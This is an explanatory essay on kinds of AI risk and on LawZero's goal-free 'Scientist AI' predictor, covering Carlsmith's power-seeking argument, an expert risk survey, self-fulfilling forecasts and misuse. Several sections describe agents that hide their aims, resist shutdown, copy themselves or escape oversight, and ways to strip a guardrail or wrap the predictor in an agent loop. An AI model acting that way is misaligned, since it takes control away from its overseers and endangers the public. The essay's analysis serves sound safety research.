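People often divide AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives people face. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, which ran as intended. According to one prominent interpretation, rigid timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis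 into a war.

Structural pressure can also contribute to what looks like an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a more accurate detector would not have helped, because the software had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had turned the braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with its competitors.

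*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or permanent collapse. In the decisive version, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock they could once have survived brings them down.

| Kind of risk | Example | Must the AI be an agent? |
|---|---|---|
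| Accident | A warning system mistakes sunlight for missiles | No |
| Misuse | A secret police force searches a crowd for a dissident | No, because a person supplies the goal |
| Structural | A state fears that a rival can find its submarines | No |
| Decisive | A superintelligent AI eliminates people who might switch it off | Yes, in the usual account |
| Accumulative | Surveillance, job losses and distrust weaken a state before a crisis | No |

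Only the decisive version normally depends on a goal-seeking AI, but a catastrophe could be just as sudden without one, for example if a false alarm started a nuclear war. Kasirzadeh suggests that the debate has focused on agents partly because it grew out of research on reinforcement learning.

The accumulative argument gives prediction a smaller role than the table might suggest. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with an imagined world in 2040 where surveillance and recommendation systems cause part of the damage, alongside fabricated videos, engineered pathogens and attacks by networks of AI agents. The scenario shows how several harms could worsen one another, but not that predictive models could cause a collapse by themselves. The 2008 crisis is better evidence for the general pattern, because mispriced debt built up for years before falling house prices exposed it, though governments were able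 to contain the damage.

### How severe do experts think these risks are?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The experts gave their answers in three rounds between September and November 2025, and could revise them after seeing what others had said. These five risks had the highest average severity, assuming that governments and companies took no new measures:

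| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

Competition and concentration of power are structural risks, which don't require an AI with goals. The experts gave AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, close to their figure for competition. They also rated finance and national security among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks.

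The survey can't show how dangerous prediction alone is, because its categories don't separate predictive models from generative or agentic ones. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both malware and autonomous weapons. The experts also weren't trained forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

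The definition of catastrophe is also broad. It includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The 2008 crisis passed the financial threshold many times over, so a high score on this scale could mean another banking crisis or a nuclear war.

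## Would a superhuman predictor without goals be safe?

Many researchers expect the worst outcomes to come from AI agents, mainly because a system with its own goals might work against the people trying to correct it. Errors such as nuclear false alarms and mispriced mortgages can do enormous damage, but they don't resist correction. For this reason, some of these researchers want to build very capable systems that only predict.

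### Why might the worst outcomes need an agent?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their model of the world is good enough to predict the effects of actions such as getting more computing power or preventing a shutdown.

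Such a system would have a reason to seek power almost whatever its objective, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with most things. Carlsmith builds a six-step argument on this: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build these systems; (2) by then, people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use; (4) some of these power-seeking systems will cause more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power; (5) the power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

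The argument excludes most predictive models because they don't seek power, which affects how people can respond to a failure. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith writes that a system that doesn't seek power may also cause a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. It is therefore harder to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it threatened everyone.

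Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a capable agent may try to prevent its own shutdown, because staying in operation helps with nearly any goal. While it is weaker than humans, its best strategy may be to hide its aims. With internet access, it could copy itself, pay people to do things or hack into infrastructure. Doing any of this requires the ability to act on the world as well as intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but lacks that ability.

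This argument is strong for failures that develop slowly and that the people in charge want to stop, but weaker where either condition is missing. A false warning of a missile attack might leave only minutes to find the mistake, and the authorities in Xinjiang did not want to stop their surveillance platform from sending people to camps. The argument also doesn't rule out smaller harms that accumulate slowly. Carlsmith makes a narrower claim, about existential catastrophe from behaviour that nobody intended, and agency probably does account for most of that danger.

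### What is the Scientist AI?

LawZero's Scientist AI is an attempt to build an intelligent system without goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety case for the central part of Scientist AI, a predictor. The predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true.

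The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. Imagine a list of every possible causal explanation of the world, each with a starting weight that is higher for shorter explanations. Every piece of data raises the weight of explanations that made it likely and lowers the weight of the others. The posterior probability of rain is the average of what all the explanations predict, weighted by how well each has done. In symbols, the target for statement $y$ in context $x$ is

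$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ stands for the starting weights and $D_n$ for the $n$ pieces of data. No computer could calculate this exactly, so LawZero plans to train a neural network to approximate it.

The training data would separate facts from what people said. Most text records claims, and people often write to persuade, flatter or deceive. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements would count as facts. If the Flat Earth Society wrote in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data would record only that it wrote this. Whether the claim is true would be a separate hypothesis, which the predictor would have to evaluate against everything else it has learned. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. A model trained to imitate that text would start repeating the statements,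 while the Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who make them.

Training would also never reward the effects of an answer, because developers would score the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data. They couldn't reward an answer because users liked it, as developers of chatbots do, or choose between versions of the predictor by what happened after people used them. Choosing between versions in this way led models in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service to change their readers' interests. The Scientist AI would still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including its own answers, but without being rewarded for causing them.

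Separate software, which people can inspect, would control the release of answers. It would first use the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the risk of harms the designers have listed. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds it.

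### How strong is the safety bound?

Training that aims at an honest predictor might still produce a dangerous one by chance. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind this guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They have in mind harms such as an escape from human oversight, which would take many false reassurances that fit together. Their main theorem is

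$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped into narrow bands by how well they do on the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within any band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

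To show why $R_{\text{shell}}$ might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm on a large scale, the predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues stress that the numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because the example does assume it. A single false belief, for instance that a certain kind of reassurance is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors.

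$C_{\text{bad}}$ may be small because nothing in the training objective directly steers training towards dangerous predictors. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$ and doesn't prove that it is low. Given this assumption, the proof takes only a few lines. Neither $C_{\text{bad}}$ nor $R_{\text{shell}}$ can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

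The wider safety case also requires that nobody has chosen the data to steer the predictor, and that even a perfect posterior would be safe to use behind the guardrail. The second condition could fail if the small risks from many answers added up to a large one. LawZero also hasn't yet provided a complete method for separating facts from claims. The theorem is therefore most useful for identifying what would have to be true for the predictor to be safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments still to come.

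The bound covers only hidden goals that arise inside the predictor. It doesn't cover mistakes that have other causes, such as predicting that a drug is safe because the data contain no sign of danger. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build with the predictor. Nearly all the harm from existing classifiers and risk scores came from mistakes or from how people used them, and a predictor that satisfies the bound could still cause harm in both ways.

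### Will tools stay tools?

The idea of a powerful AI without goals is older than LawZero. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. A tool like Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky suggested that a far more capable tool could calculate which action would best serve some aim, then show the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent would do the same calculation and then take the action itself.

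The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push people to let predictive software act on its own. Having a person approve every action slows the software down, so a company that lets its software act will tend to beat one that doesn't. Gwern also argued that agents would become better at prediction, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to spend more time on and when to use other programs.

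Carlsmith partly supports both sides. Classifying proteins or translating a text doesn't seem to require planning, and perhaps most valuable tasks are like this. But planning is useful for many other tasks, and it may be the most efficient way to build a capable system, or may emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. Gwern's view has so far matched events better. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reported that by 2025 the leading AI companies were focusing on agents that could plan and act across almost any task.

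LawZero answers that a predictor can be useful without replacing agents. It could check the actions an agent proposes and block the risky ones, which would make it more valuable as agents spread. For research, Bengio and colleagues propose software that suggests the experiments most likely to decide between theories, while humans choose which to carry out. A separate generator would come up with hypotheses for the predictor to judge, taking over part of the searching that Gwern thought would give agents their advantage. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a biased or even misleading generator is acceptable as long as the predictor that checks its work is neutral.

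Still, if two theories fit the data equally well, the predictor would average over both without trying to find out which is right. An agent that ran an experiment to test them would soon know more. Gwern's argument suggests that people may not be content with a pure predictor, but it doesn't show that one would be dangerous. Laws could make predictors more attractive by making agents more expensive to deploy, and such laws would be easier to accept if a predictor delivered many of the same benefits.

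### Which self-fulfilling forecast would it give?

Even a predictor not connected to other software affects the world if people read its forecasts. In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, the makers of a machine built only to predict begin to worry that it will favour forecasts that make themselves true. Self-fulfilling predictions from hospital models can already harm patients when doctors act on them. A superhuman predictor might also find several forecasts that would each come true if issued, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could then in effect choose among them.

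Suppose, in an invented example, that a newspaper publishes an AI forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is 20%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 20%. If it is 99%, almost everyone hurries to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are correct. Developers often measure accuracy by log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and a correct forecast of $p$ has an expected log loss of

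$$L(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| Published forecast | Runs per 100 such banks | Expected log loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 20 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.06 |

If developers selected predictors for accuracy on their own published forecasts, they would favour the one that causes the run, even if nobody wanted a run. This selection favours the more predictable outcome, which isn't always the harmful one. If the two correct forecasts were a 1% and an 80% chance of a run, it would favour the 1% forecast, because that outcome is more certain.

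Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the best-scoring forecast often isn't even correct. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting an honest belief. Log loss and squared error both qualify. The guarantee fails once the forecast itself can change the outcome. In the paper's own bank example, publishing a probability $p$ leads to a run with probability

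$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. But under the quadratic score, a version of squared error, the best forecast works out at 100%, although a run would then follow only about 95% of the time. As with the exam predictions, exaggerating pays because it makes people more predictable.

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed removing this incentive with a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Developers can train it by hiding some answers at random and scoring only those, so that no forecast can affect the outcome used to score it. For the invented bank, there is then a single correct answer, perhaps 15%, and no reward for causing a run. But the newspaper's readers want to know what will happen when they do see the forecast. Printing 15% may change the true chance, so an editor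 still has to consider the effect of printing it. Bengio and colleagues add that if the imagined world contradicts the training data, the data may no longer determine a single answer.

Better scoring rules only partly solve the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a correct one, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. These rules penalise mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with them might be inaccurate over much of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can achieve this accuracy in general. Even where the rules work, they favour either the highest or the lowest correct forecast. In the newspaper example, that is 99% or 20%, depending on how the designer built the rule, and the designer would have to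 know in advance which was better.

Developers could instead repeatedly retrain the predictor on the results of its own forecasts, which rewards it for matching outcomes but not for changing them. With the formula above, the forecast settles at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. The predictor no longer gains by causing runs, but how likely depositors are to panic now depends on the forecast it happened to start with.

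LawZero would have the predictor estimate the chance of a run for each forecast the newspaper might publish. Each of these questions has one answer, even when several forecasts are self-fulfilling. A forecast $q$ is consistent if

$$q = Q(\text{run}\mid \text{the newspaper publishes } q),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate. The surrounding software then chooses among the consistent forecasts by rules that people have written and checked. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would allow it to choose the one with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 20%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, it also gives 20%. But if the consistent forecasts were 1% and 80%, it would give 80%, and the bank would probably fail because the software was designed not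 to care.

Choosing by predicted harm is therefore the better rule, although it makes the software's designers responsible for deciding whose losses count. They could also have it publish nothing. Either way, the choice is only as good as the estimates behind it, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately as an open problem.

### What if the predictor models another AI?

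Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues describe a different danger in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Suppose someone asks a model trained to predict text for a brilliant research paper from 2040. If the model predicts that AI systems will be writing the best papers by then, its most accurate answer is the paper such a system would write. If that system would try to manipulate its readers, an accurate prediction will include the manipulation, so a predictor without goals can still produce text that serves the goals of the system it predicts.

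One proposed precaution is to ask the predictor about worlds in which powerful AI is unlikely to exist. Another is to request only work that humans could plausibly have produced. Both reduce the risk, but they also limit how far the answers can exceed human ability, and exceeding it was the reason for building a superhuman predictor.

LawZero's design avoids the most direct version of this problem, because its predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true instead of writing what an author would say. It is also hard to convey a persuasive message through a single probability. Fornasiere and colleagues also propose preventing the public from asking how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. The guardrail can't work under the same restriction, because it must predict what people and other AI systems will do with an answer.

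A hidden agent might also enter through the explanations the predictor relies on. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reply that an explanation that encodes a secret agenda has to be longer, and that ten extra bits of description reduce its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. This penalty works as long as the longer explanation doesn't fit the data much better than its rivals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also concede in their 2026 paper that the network might contain knowledge it can't express as statements, which inspectors would have trouble finding.

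### Safe in itself, or safe in anyone's hands?

If all of LawZero's assumptions hold, the predictor itself would be safe, because it would have no goals to pursue and no reason to deceive. People could still use it to cause harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain how a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to achieve some goal, doing it, and reporting what happened. The predictor wouldn't need to suggest the actions. Ordinary software could produce a thousand candidates and keep the one with the highest predicted chance of success, much as a search used toxicity scores to produce a list of possible poisons.

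The resulting agent could have all three properties that worry Carlsmith. The loop would do the planning, and the user would supply the objective. Strategic awareness would come from the predictor, because an accurate model of the world includes the effects of gaining money, weapons or control of a government.

The guardrail prevents this only while it stays in place. A thief who copied the model could remove the guardrail, and a government that owned the model could rewrite the list of harms. An army that used the predictor to find its enemies could leave their deaths off the list. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access would need to be restricted and regulated, though they are optimistic about building a safe public interface. LawZero says that the predictor could estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle but wouldn't care about the principle.

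Making the predictor more honest would not reduce this danger and could increase it. A dictator who asks which officers are planning a coup is better served by a truthful answer than by one from a system with its own agenda. Protecting against that user would require controlling who holds the model and what they may connect it to.
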